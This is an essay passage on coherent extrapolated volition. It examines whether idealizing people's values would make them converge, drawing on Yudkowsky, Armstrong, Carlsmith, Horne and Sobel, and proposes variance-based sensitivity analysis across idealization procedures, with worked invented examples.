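### Does extrapolation bring people closer?

Yudkowsky thought several kinds of disagreement would shrink under extrapolation. Some people disagree because they guess differently about the facts, and knowing more would correct those guesses. Others have found poor solutions to a problem and would find better ones if they thought faster. Some disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wished we were, or from decisions we would not want our volitions to include.

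He also argued that loving wishes reinforce each other, while hateful ones cancel out. In Belfast, Catholics and Protestants hated each other, so each side opposed what the other wanted. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other. This helps produce agreement only if extrapolation makes people more loving. Yudkowsky thought that most people probably wished to be more loving, but he called his own intuition "worthless reasoning" and worried that only 20 per cent of people might be nice. People who love everyone can also disagree about what is good for everyone, as missionaries of rival religions do.

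Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". He considered a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite or compassionate in daily life, but a better guide to how they vote, what charities they support and how they would use political power. If each could redesign the universe, ideology would be the best guide to the result, and the universe that one of them considered paradise would almost always be hell for the others.

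Armstrong thought that practical life and contact with other people keep everyday morality similar from person to person, while large-scale ideals develop without those constraints. He expected these ideals to dominate what we would want if we were the people we wished we were. Growing up together is supposed to reconcile the ideals, but he thought including this condition merely obscured the difficulty.

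Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) makes a similar argument using the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong but disagree about what to do with the universe. Alexander found the same conflict among his own moral intuitions. He wanted to follow all the lines at once, so every destination seemed awful once they separated. If Fred is like this, extrapolation could increase his muddle as well as his disagreements with his neighbours.

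Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good, argues, as Yudkowsky does, that much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the essay also argues that people agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and that this agreement will break down as technology lets people pursue their final goals more directly. For example, a life optimized for pleasure might contain fewer and fewer meaningful preferences, which would look like a loss to anyone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying preferences.

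Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. The distance depends on whether anything pulls them towards the same place. If their steps are random and independent, they will typically be 10 times as far apart after 100 times as many steps. If each step also takes them a tenth of the way back towards a common point, the typical gap levels off at about 2.3 times the gap after one step. Good arguments might pull people together in this way, but nobody has measured this effect for extrapolated people.

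Yudkowsky and Armstrong could both be right about different stages of extrapolation. In an invented example, factual mistakes contribute 100 units to the variance of people's views, and this contribution halves with every decade of reflection. Differences in ideals contribute 4 units at first and another 4 each decade. Total variance falls from 104 to 26 over the first four decades, then rises to 36 over the next four. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that extrapolation brings people's views together, even though they diverged during the last four decades.

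Armstrong's solution was to reverse the order, first constructing humanity's coherent volition and then extrapolating it. That would use the agreement people already have on everyday matters, but it would preserve disagreements that rest on mistakes. If half a village asks for box A and half for box B, the village has no agreed choice to extrapolate. An AI could notice that they all want the diamond, but noticing this already requires some extrapolation.

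In the comments, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky replied that the procedure would mostly eliminate abstract thinking of the kind Armstrong described. The AI would replace a fundamentalist's expectations about each plan with its own, as in the case of the glass of bleach, rather than tell the fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and then model the screaming that followed. The commenter admitted not having formulated the issue explicitly when the proposal was written, and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges. I expect this substitution to help with a Marxist who can picture daily life in a commune, but less with plans for a galaxy full of minds unlike ours.

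Other commenters discussed why people agree in everyday life. One thought that social constraints produced agreement with little effort, and another objected that such constraints change behaviour quickly but values only slowly. Forethought describes a case where pressure eventually seems to have changed beliefs. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If moral agreement often arises like this, the outcome of an extrapolation will depend on which pressures the simulated environment contains.

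People with incompatible views can each expect humanity to converge on their own views, so their confidence is poor evidence that it would. One commenter wrote sarcastically that everyone who disagreed with his or her ideology would get over their errors once extrapolated. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2004, when he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who favoured extrapolating further because they expected all of humanity to see the light of Islam.

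One commenter thought people could compromise on a joint set of goals even if their values stayed different. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates how much they might gain, using an imaginary good called consensium that everybody values. Each person gets a utility of 1 if people spend their resources separately on what only they care about, and 1,000 if they all agree to fund consensium.

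Such bargains are not always available. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that groups with linear preferences, which value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, are much less likely to find trades that benefit everyone. Some groups might also threaten to produce things that others hate unless they receive more resources. Even a successful bargain could leave people's values as far apart as before, and their support for the shared plan might disappear if their bargaining power changed. An AI would therefore need to record whether people agree because they want the same thing or because they made a deal.

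## Why different idealizations may produce different values

Suppose an AI extrapolates Fred's volition twice, with a perfect model of his mind and no chance events. In the first extrapolation, he reads philosophy for ten years and ends up wanting to leave his village. In the second, he listens to the village elders for ten years and ends up wanting to stay. Perhaps at least one of these results is wrong about what is good for Fred. Or perhaps Fred's present values don't determine an answer, in which case the between-setting variation is a fact about Fred and better methods won't remove it.

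### Watches and ice cream

The philosopher David Enoch compared idealization to repairing a watch, an analogy that Sobel (2009) presents and answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Charging a watch's battery and cleaning its mechanism makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If a reading of three o'clock made it three o'clock, the reading would be right whatever the state of the battery. The time's independence is also the only reason two watches that disagree can't both be right.

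Many philosophers who favour idealization are subjectivists, who hold that idealized desires make things good for a person rather than reveal what was already good. Enoch argued that such philosophers have no good reason to idealize. Sobel replied that they do, because people should know what their options would be like. To find someone's favourite ice cream, for example, a careful tester might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. The tester can do all this without assuming that one flavour is best independently of the taster.

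Even a subjectivist can treat some variation between settings as error. If Fred prefers peach ice cream except just after brushing his teeth, the exception is due to the toothpaste. Tasting works as a test of Fred's preference because it leaves his tastes much as they were.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) concerns choices that change the person. As Norlin (1995) explained in a review, someone deciding whether to be sympathetic or obtuse towards other people is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Rosati argued that an advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

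She also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To understand how much Fred's blunt remarks hurt his friends, his advisor would have to empathize with them. But if Fred has no empathy, he may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. This also complicates measurement, because an experimenter who meant to change only Fred's information might also change his motives.

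Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He added that her arguments apply only to advisors who know everything about the options, and that she might accept an advisor who knows all that the person is capable of knowing. This weaker requirement seems sensible, but it adds another setting, the time allowed for learning, because Fred could learn much more in thirty years than in three.

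Others defended the fully informed advisor. Beaulieu (1997) argued that a person's ideals are part of their motivational system, so full information can help them decide what kind of person to be. Anton Tupa argued in his 2006 thesis, which the writer Gwern discusses in *Against utilitarianism*, that an advisor can assess a life from facts about it without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. If Tupa is right, one advisor could compare sympathy with obtuseness, but advisors with the same facts might still give different answers.

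### Too many voices

Sobel criticized full-information accounts years before he defended idealization against Enoch. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concluded that identifying a person's well-being with their fully informed preferences "is unworkable". One of his objections, known as "too many voices", was that Fred's idealized selves from different dates may give conflicting advice.

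If picking one date is arbitrary, we could combine the views of fully informed Freds of every age, but then we need a rule for trading one off against another. Or we could claim that they would all agree, but that isn't obviously true.

Two of his other objections concern how an advisor becomes informed. They assume that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life may bias the person's experience of another. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument as a choice between procedures. A serial advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all. An amnesiac advisor forgets each life before starting the next, then recovers all the memories at the end.

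Suppose Fred tries life as a trader and then as a monk. If he keeps his memories throughout, he experiences the monastery as a former trader. If he forgets trading before he becomes a monk, he comes to the monastery fresh, but later has to compare two sets of memories from a perspective he had in neither life. Fred could therefore recommend a different life depending on the procedure, even though he tried the same two lives in both.

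Gwern responded by allowing the advisor to err, so that it could lack some information or occasionally contradict itself. Gwern also thought the argument would count against any moral system, because any moral system can face questions that no computation can answer. This is a good defence of approximate methods, but if the serial and amnesiac Freds disagree, we can call one mistaken only if there is a correct answer. One commenter suggested that when some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, the two lives may be incomparable.

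A one-sentence definition of an idealization can fit several different procedures. In Peter Railton's version, something is good for Fred if his fully informed self, contemplating Fred's situation, would want Fred to want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, offers four interpretations of this definition and rejects three. The informed self can't want Fred to have a desire that would be irrational for him, so we have to specify how Fred could rationally acquire it. This limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey to Fred. An informed self who could show Fred films might therefore recommend more than an informed self who could only send letters.

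### Greenie's ideal selves

The philosopher Alex Horne argues that one person can have several ideal selves who reject one another. In Horne's example, Greenie wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-tech investment banker. She might also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist who enjoys planning attacks, loves her comrades and finds the work deeply meaningful.

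Perhaps one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, but she might find them equally attractive and be unable to choose. If nobody could appreciate them all at once, Greenie has several ideal selves. The conservationist and the marine biologist would probably get along. But the eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist for living comfortably and contributing so little, and the eco-terrorist's violence would horrify the conservationist. They find each other so repulsive partly because they started with the same values.

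Information can narrow a person's options or add to them. Someone who longs to be a famous athlete may lose interest after learning how tedious the training is. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit doesn't want one, but might love it after a taste. Horne worries that Greenie, who has never considered blowing up power stations, might find that the idea suits her if she were fully informed.

One of the ways Horne considers to break the tie is to choose the ideal self with the simplest or most elegant values. But if elegance is part of being ideal, all the ideal selves already have it. If it isn't, a subjectivist needs a reason to impose it on Greenie.

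We could instead choose the ideal self closest to the present Greenie, but closeness can be measured in many ways. Suppose the banker keeps nine of her ten desires and loses the strongest, while the conservationist keeps the strongest and loses four others. The banker is closer if we count the desires kept, but the conservationist may be closer if we weight them by strength. Horne also doubts that closeness should give an ideal self authority, since we idealized Greenie because her present self makes mistakes.

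The ideal selves could also vote. Horne expects that a suitable voting rule exists and that extreme lives would probably lose. But the choice of rule can determine the result, as an invented example with 100 ideal selves shows:

| Ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Banker | Marine biologist | Conservationist |
| 35 | Conservationist | Marine biologist | Banker |
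| 25 | Marine biologist | Conservationist | Banker |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Greenie should become a banker. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters turn to their second choice, the conservationist beats the banker by 60 to 40. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the marine biologist wins with 125 points, ahead of the conservationist with 95 and the banker with 80.

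Horne's main objection to voting is that Greenie couldn't work out the result herself, and might have no motivation to follow it if she could, especially if the winner's supporters had contradictory reasons. An AI could calculate the result for her, but that wouldn't make her care about it.

### Choosing the procedure

Idealization would be much easier if people stored their values in one place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot in its code. They could make Clippy smarter and then check that the goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, and their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. According to the subjectivist view Carlsmith examines, a person's values are whatever the right idealization produces, so we can't identify the right idealization by checking whether it preserved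 that person's values.

Full information can correct mistakes about means, as when someone takes a robot dog to the park believing it is a happy puppy, but it can't settle every conflict between ends. Suppose Fred wants both to travel and to look after his parents. If he knew all the facts, he would know what he would lose by each choice, but not how much of one to give up for the other. Carlsmith's argument draws on David Hume's idea that facts alone can't determine what someone should want for its own sake, so if knowing some of the facts can't resolve such a conflict, knowing all of them can't either.

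Knowing everything might also require a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself urging him to create intricate patterns of light rather than a world of happy puppies, for reasons the actual Carlsmith can't understand. The larger Carlsmith may have found something precious or may have gone wrong. Carlsmith doubts that "full information" is enough to distinguish these two cases.

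A more detailed procedure would require further choices, such as how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about particular cases. Scientists may favour simple theories because the truth is often simple. That isn't a reason to favour simple values if there is no independent truth about values.

We could let Fred's present attitudes choose the procedure. CEV does this in part, since it extrapolates people as "more the people we wished we were". But Fred may wish to be both calmer and more passionate. Carlsmith says that using the best procedure to settle such a conflict is like telling people who disagree about voting rules to hold a vote under the best rule. Fred's choice of procedure might also depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast.

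Even if a person clearly prefers one method of reflection, that preference might not settle which method to use. If someone wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, she has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the desire about a desire should take priority. A person might also be wrong about how to reflect. Suppose Fred's preferred method would make him stop loving his children. He could accept this result, but he could also reasonably decide that the method was flawed.

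Letting an idealized Fred choose the procedure is circular, because we first need a procedure to idealize him. Requiring only that the Fred a procedure produces approve of it is far too weak a test. A Fred brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it made him want paperclips. Philosophy, prayer, travel and brainwashing would all pass if each produced a Fred who approved of it.

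Yudkowsky left open whether different starting definitions of CEV could settle into different self-consistent results. Carlsmith's argument is a reason to expect that they could, and that self-consistency wouldn't show which result to trust.

Adding more checks also provides no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of Fred reflect for a thousand years, and ten others check every step, we could ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years. One of Carlsmith's readers proposed starting with small improvements that Fred already trusts, such as protection from danger and time to think, and letting each improved Fred choose the next. This seems a good way to begin, but the reader still expected hard questions about the best idealization to return once Fred had fixed the most obvious problems.

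### Who decides what counts

An AI must decide which procedures are admissible before it can measure between-setting variation. Almost anybody's values will look very unstable if it counts brainwashing, and it will find no between-setting variation if it counts only one procedure.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Fred, an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. He might now call the novel brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it a revelation. Suppose three procedures without the novel leave him an altruist and three with it make him an egoist. An AI that excludes the novel will count only the first three and report complete agreement, while one that allows it will count all six and report an even split.

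One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. This rules out a pattern of pixels that could convince Fred of anything, but it also counts against his love for his home town, since he would have loved another town if he had grown up there. The novel passes the test because a different message might not have converted him.

People may disagree about which procedures to allow, even for their own extrapolation. A monk might trust only silent reflection, and a politician only open debate. If the AI uses only procedures that everyone accepts, it may have none. If it uses every procedure that anyone accepts, it will include some that lock in a person's beliefs before they have heard any objections. People could vote on which procedures to use, but they would need a voting rule. Idealizing them before the vote would require a procedure that they have not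 yet agreed on.

It is also unclear whether the people choosing the procedures should see the results first. Critics of subjectivism suspect philosophers of designing idealizations to produce the answers they already wanted. Sobel pointed out that experts can test ice cream under double-blind conditions, in which even the test's designer doesn't see the answers. An AI could similarly fix its list of procedures before the first run. But if a procedure makes Fred stop loving his children, that may be a good reason to distrust it, and nobody would have known this in advance. The AI could fix the list, publish every result, and separately show how the results change if someone excludes a procedure, along with that person's reason.

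### Convergence, consensus and vagueness

Carlsmith guesses that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started, but he regards this as an empirical question. He accepts that, with enough time and checking, a wide range of procedures might lead Fred to the same values. The choice of procedure would then hardly matter, and there would be an answer about Fred's idealized values even though nobody had found a uniquely correct procedure.

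A weaker kind of agreement might be enough for many purposes. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would be mistakes for him however the other disagreements were resolved. The ideal selves might also prefer one another's worlds to the one he would create without reflecting. For example, two ideal Freds might each rate their own favourite future at 100, the other's at 60, and the present Fred's plan at 20. Both would then consider either future a large improvement on that plan. Greenie's eco-terrorist and conservationist might not rate each other's futures so highly.

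Others would accept some indeterminacy as ordinary vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are definitely bald. The commenter on *Against utilitarianism* who thought that some lives were incomparable also argued that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, and that one that did might be too precise. In a 2006 thesis that Gwern describes, Stephen Campbell similarly asks for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. This view is reassuring if the unclear cases are choices between similar lives, but less so if they include whether Greenie should study fish or bomb power stations.

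### Letting Greenie choose

Horne's solution is to let the actual Greenie decide. If she could survey all her ideal selves, she would choose one to trust, and what that self wanted for her would determine what she should do. One objection is that Greenie may be confused and badly informed, which was why we wanted to idealize her. Horne replies that idealization has already removed the options that depended on ignorance or inconsistency. Every remaining self is equally ideal, so Greenie is free to pick the one that appeals to her.

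Greenie can't escape her choice simply by switching to another self the next day. If she commits to marine biology on Monday, her ideal selves on Tuesday will take account of that commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it. They may still include a banker, but she will be different from Monday's ideal banker.

This solution respects Greenie's freedom, and it doesn't favour the ideal self most like her. Horne allows that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel this was what she had been looking for all along. Other people would have good reason to object if an AI then helped her.

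Horne's solution also depends on Greenie having a definite response to the ideal selves, as Horne acknowledges. An AI could test this approximately by describing a few of these selves to her in different orders. If she always chose the marine biologist, the solution would look promising. If she chose whichever life she heard about last, the indeterminacy would remain.

Carlsmith also thinks that people must sometimes create their values by choosing, rather than discover them. He goes further than Horne in thinking that a person may reject an ideal self even if every procedure leads to it. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to obey that self. If this is right, an AI could learn from convergence what Fred would come to value, but Fred wouldn't be obliged to accept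 it.

### A theory of value or a procedure for an AI

Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguished defining a person's good from discovering it, and argued on that basis that some of these objections are a bigger problem for philosophical theories than for CEV. A definition has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, while an AI following CEV needs only enough accuracy to work out what sort of superintelligence would lead to what Yudkowsky called a "Nice Place to Live". A parliament of extrapolated Freds might be accurate enough for this even if no member could appreciate every possible life.

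One commenter thought they had this backwards, because a theory should be no more precise than its subject. A theory of heaps of sand, for example, should be vague about how many grains make a heap. But a procedure may have to give a definite answer because someone has to act on it.

I think the distinction helps with some indeterminacy but not all of it. If the admissible procedures give different answers about which of a hundred futures is best for Fred, but all rate every one of the hundred as good, the AI doesn't need to find the best one. But if the future that one procedure ranks highest is terrible by the standards of another, a more accurate approximation won't help unless there is a correct answer to approximate. To tell these cases apart, an AI has to work out how each idealized Fred would rate the futures the others prefer, as well as which future he would choose.

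## Sensitivity analysis across idealization settings

Yudkowsky suggested that a CEV might survey the "space" of possible starting procedures, and of the self-consistent procedures they lead to, to see whether one obviously stood out as best. He didn't explain how to conduct the survey. Climate scientists and engineers have a similar problem when their models need many uncertain inputs. They use sensitivity analysis, which divides the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs.

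Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the output is without identifying the inputs responsible. In Fred's case, it would measure how much his answers vary, while sensitivity analysis would work out how much of that variation comes from the length of his reflection and how much from the order of his lessons.

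There seems to be no published sensitivity analysis of extrapolated volition. Analyzing a real person's volition this way would require a working extrapolation procedure, and *Position* points out that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem".

The nearest work uses simplified models of reflection. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) simulates agents who adjust their particular judgements and general principles until the two fit together. The model scores an agent on how well its principles account for its judgements, how systematic the principles are, and how faithful it stays to its original judgements. In one example, an agent initially believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but a principle that explains the agent's other judgements forbids this. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10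 on the three scores, the agent adopts the principle and gives up the judgement. An agent with a higher weight on faithfulness might have kept it.

These weights are much like idealization settings, since they determine how an agent reflects rather than what it believes at the start. Freivogel's main simulations varied the arguments and the starting judgements but kept the weights fixed, so they don't show how much the results depend on the weights.

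### Changing one setting at a time

The obvious way to test a setting is to change it, leave everything else alone and see whether Fred's answer changes. Suppose the question is whether Fred should leave his village. He can reflect for three years or thirty, and he may or may not learn what life is like elsewhere. In this invented example, the four combinations give these results:

| Years of reflection | Learns about life elsewhere? | Fred's conclusion |
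|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Stay |
| 30 | No | Stay |
| 3 | Yes | Stay |
| 30 | Yes | Leave |

When a tester changes one setting at a time, the conclusion can depend on the starting row. A tester who starts with the first row finds that changing only the years or only the lessons has no effect on Fred's answer, and concludes that neither setting matters. A tester who starts with the last row finds that either change reverses Fred's answer, and concludes that both settings are decisive.

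Changing one setting at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of settings grows. With ten yes-or-no settings, it covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric argument for settings that vary continuously. If the possible combinations fill a cube and the tester moves out from the centre along one axis at a time, every test lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. This sphere fills about half of the cube's volume in three dimensions, but its equivalent in ten dimensions fills only 0.25 per cent. Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42 per cent of the papers failed to explore the combinations properly.

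An earlier version of the review, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), suggests some reasons why modellers still vary one input at a time. They are comfortable with their baseline and don't want to move far from it, and if only one input has changed, it must have caused any change in the output. The first reason is much weaker for extrapolated volition, because it is doubtful that any one procedure deserves to be the baseline.

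### First-order and total indices

The standard alternative comes from Sobol' (1990), who proved in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* that a function of many inputs can be split into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the output splits in the same way. Sobol' also gave a way to estimate how much the inputs matter by running the model at random points.

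With ten inputs there are 1,023 such parts, so analysts usually report just two numbers for each input. Let V be the outcome as a number and Xⱼ the value of setting j. The first-order index is

Sⱼ = Var(E[V | Xⱼ]) / Var(V)

For each value of setting j, we average V over all the other settings. The numerator is the variance of these averages, which is the part of the variation that setting j causes by itself. In *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017) explain Sⱼ as the average fraction by which fixing setting j would reduce the variance.

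The total index is

Tⱼ = E[Var(V | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(V)

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the settings except j. This is the average fraction of the variance that would remain if someone fixed all the other settings and left only j free. It includes every interaction that involves j.

Now apply both to Fred. Count staying as 0 and leaving as 1, and treat the two values of each setting as equally likely.

- Fred leaves in one of the four combinations. The mean is 1/4 and the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.
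- With three years of reflection the average is 0, and with thirty years it is 1/2. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index for years is 1/16 ÷ 3/16 = 1/3.
- If Fred doesn't learn about life elsewhere, changing the years makes no difference, so the variance is 0. If he does, it is 1/4. The average is 1/8, so the total index for years is 1/8 ÷ 3/16 = 2/3.

Each of the two settings alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. The total indices add up to 4/3 because each includes the interaction.

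For yes-or-no questions, the indices can also be defined by how often runs disagree. Two runs with randomly chosen settings disagree about leaving 37.5 per cent of the time. If they must use the same number of years, they disagree 25 per cent of the time, and this reduction of one-third is the first-order index for years. If they must use the same lessons and may differ only in years, they also disagree 25 per cent of the time, and the total index for years is this rate divided by the original one, or two-thirds.

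First-order indices can all be 0 even when the settings determine the outcome. Suppose instead that Fred leaves if exactly one of the two settings differs from the first row. However many years he reflects, he leaves in half the cases, so the first-order index for years is 0, and so is the one for lessons. But both total indices are 1. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives an analogy from chemistry, in which the amounts of two elements may each matter little alone but matter greatly together because the important substances are compounds of both.

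### Carrying out the analysis

An AI with a working extrapolation procedure could apply the method to Fred in six steps.

1. Choose what to compare. This might be the action Fred recommends, his ranking of several options, or a number such as the share of his harvest he wants to give away.
2. List the settings, the range of each, and how likely each value is. Reflection might last from three to thirty years, for example, with the village elders, travelling merchants or nobody for company.
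3. Draw N combinations at random. For each setting, make a copy of every combination in which only that setting has been drawn again.
4. Run the procedure on all the originals and copies. With k settings this takes N(k + 1) runs, so ten settings and 1,000 combinations require 11,000 runs.
5. Compare each original with its copies.
6. Divide up the variation. For a numerical outcome, the average of half the squared difference between originals and copies, divided by the overall variance, is an estimate of the total index.

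Step 3 still changes one setting at a time, but it starts from many combinations of settings rather than a single baseline. In Fred's case, about half of the starting combinations would include lessons about life elsewhere, so the AI would see that the years mattered.

These formulas require independent settings, but some settings constrain each other. For example, Fred can't read 10,000 books in three years. The AI could leave out impossible combinations, but then the variance would no longer split neatly into a contribution from each setting. Redefining the settings would often work better, such as by replacing the number of books with the number of books per year.

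The analysis should also account for chance. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of AI models that gave identical results when rerun exactly, so any difference after a rewording had to come from the wording. This isolates the effect of one change, but a single fixed sequence of chance events may be unusual. The AI could instead treat chance as another input and resample it like the others.

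In the earlier example, Fred approved of unrequested advice in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 if he learned history before physics. If the two orders are equally likely, the order of lessons has a first-order index of about 0.25, and chance accounts for the other 0.75. Someone who knew the order and guessed the more common answer would still be wrong in a quarter of runs.

### Using the indices

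Modellers use high first-order indices to decide what to investigate next. If most of the uncertainty in a flood forecast comes from rainfall, they can install more rain gauges. The same approach works when an AI is unsure about some fact in Fred's brain. But how long Fred ought to reflect can't be measured, so somebody has to choose a value. Among settings like this, the one with the highest index is the one where choosing a value would remove the most variation, and that choice may also be the one most worth debating.

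The AI should therefore measure the effect of the idealization settings separately from that of the unknown facts about Fred. Sobol′ defined his indices for groups of inputs as well as single ones, so all the settings could form one group, and the unknown facts and chance another. If the settings had a first-order index of 0.1 as a group, the second group would have a total index of 0.9, and a better brain scan might help more than a debate about procedures. If the settings' index were 0.9 instead, even a perfect scan would leave most of the variation.

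Low total indices identify the settings that hardly matter. Sobol′ proved that fixing such a setting at a random value has at least an even chance of producing an error, measured as a share of the variance, of less than three times the setting's total index. For an index of 0.02, the error is at least as likely as not to be below 6 per cent. People who disagree about such a setting might still agree to fix it.

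They should first check for important effects that the variance doesn't capture, though. Suppose a setting affects Fred's recommendation in only one combination in a thousand, but in that combination he recommends poisoning the village well. The setting's total index for Fred's choice of action could be tiny even though the setting is important.

### How different are two outcomes?

The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on how it measures differences between outcomes. Suppose four runs of Fred's extrapolation rate four uses for an empty field from 0 to 100, and that the ratings are comparable between runs:

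| Use | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 90 | 88 | 90 | 20 |
| School | 88 | 90 | 30 | 95 |
| Pond | 50 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Quarry | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Suppose the AI follows run 1 and plants an orchard. It can measure how much another run differs from run 1 in at least three ways. It can count the pairs of options that the two runs rank in opposite orders, which statisticians call the Kendall distance. It can check whether the recommended action changes. Or it can calculate the regret, which is how much worse the orchard is than the other run's top-ranked option, by that run's standards.

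| Compared with run 1 | Pairs reversed, out of 6 | Does the action change? | Regret from planting the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Run 3 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Run 4 | 1 | Yes | 75 |

Run 3's ranking differs most from the others, but only in how it orders options that the AI wouldn't choose anyway. Only regret shows the difference between runs 2 and 4. Their rankings are identical, but planting an orchard would hardly matter to the Fred of run 2 and would be a serious loss to the Fred of run 4.

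Regret also depends on which run the AI follows. If it followed run 4 and built the school, the regret by the standards of run 1 would be just 2. An analysis should therefore compare the runs in both directions and report the largest regret as well as the average.

The share of runs in which the action changes is probably the easiest figure to explain, but it too needs a stated baseline. In the example about leaving the village, 25 per cent of combinations differ from the first row, while two randomly chosen combinations disagree 37.5 per cent of the time. The second figure doesn't depend on a baseline and also works for more than two actions. An AI can divide it among the settings as before, by measuring how often two runs disagree when they share a setting.

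Distances between rankings are more useful when the AI doesn't yet know which options will be available. If the school and the orchard both turned out to be impossible, the Fred of run 1 would want a pond and the Fred of run 3 would want a quarry. A measure based only on their first choices would not have detected this difference.

### When averages mislead

Suppose the question is how many days a week the villagers should keep silent. Fred says one day in half of the runs and five in the other half. The mean is three days and the standard deviation is two. Both would be the same if his answers were spread evenly over the whole numbers from zero to six. But in the first case, an AI that chose three days would be following an answer that no run had given. It should report the two clusters, how many runs fall into each, and which settings lead to them.

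Variance-based indices can also miss the reason for a split. Suppose that after a short reflection Fred always says "three days", but after a long one he is equally likely to say "one" or "five". The average is three either way, so the length of reflection has a first-order index of 0, even though it determines whether he has a settled view. Its total index is 1/2 if the analysis treats chance as an input. If the AI averages repeated runs before comparing the settings, it will find no variation.

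Moment-independent measures avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions. Saltelli and colleagues accept them alongside variance-based measures in the 2017 version of their review. If the two lengths are equally likely, Fred says three days in half of all runs. Fixing the length at the shorter value raises this to 100 per cent, and fixing it at the longer value lowers it to zero. A measure based on these changes would show that the length matters.

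Averaging utilities across runs also requires a common scale. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the utilities of run 4 were ten times as large, that Fred would make the same choices, but the regret from planting the orchard would rise from 75 to 750, and the variance between runs would change too. The figures in the table are meaningful only because the example assumed a common scale, and nobody has shown how to construct one for different idealized versions of a person.

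Rescaling every run so that its best option scores 100 and its worst scores 0 would make the calculation possible, but the answer would then depend on which bad options are on the list. In run 4, the rescaled regret is 88. Suppose someone adds poisoning the well to the list, and the Fred of run 4 gives it −900 on his original scale. The same regret then falls to less than 8, although he feels no differently about orchards and schools.

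Rankings and recommended actions can be compared without a common utility scale, but they don't show how much is at stake. An AI should report regret alongside them and state how it scaled the utilities.

### Multiverse analysis

Statisticians face a related problem when they prepare data for analysis. They have to decide which participants to exclude, how to define categories and how to treat extreme values, and several answers may be reasonable. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that the same raw data therefore lead to many possible data sets, each with its own result. They proposed that researchers analyse all of these data sets, which they called a multiverse, rather than just one. Their example, a study of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, showed that a single data set could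 be misleading.

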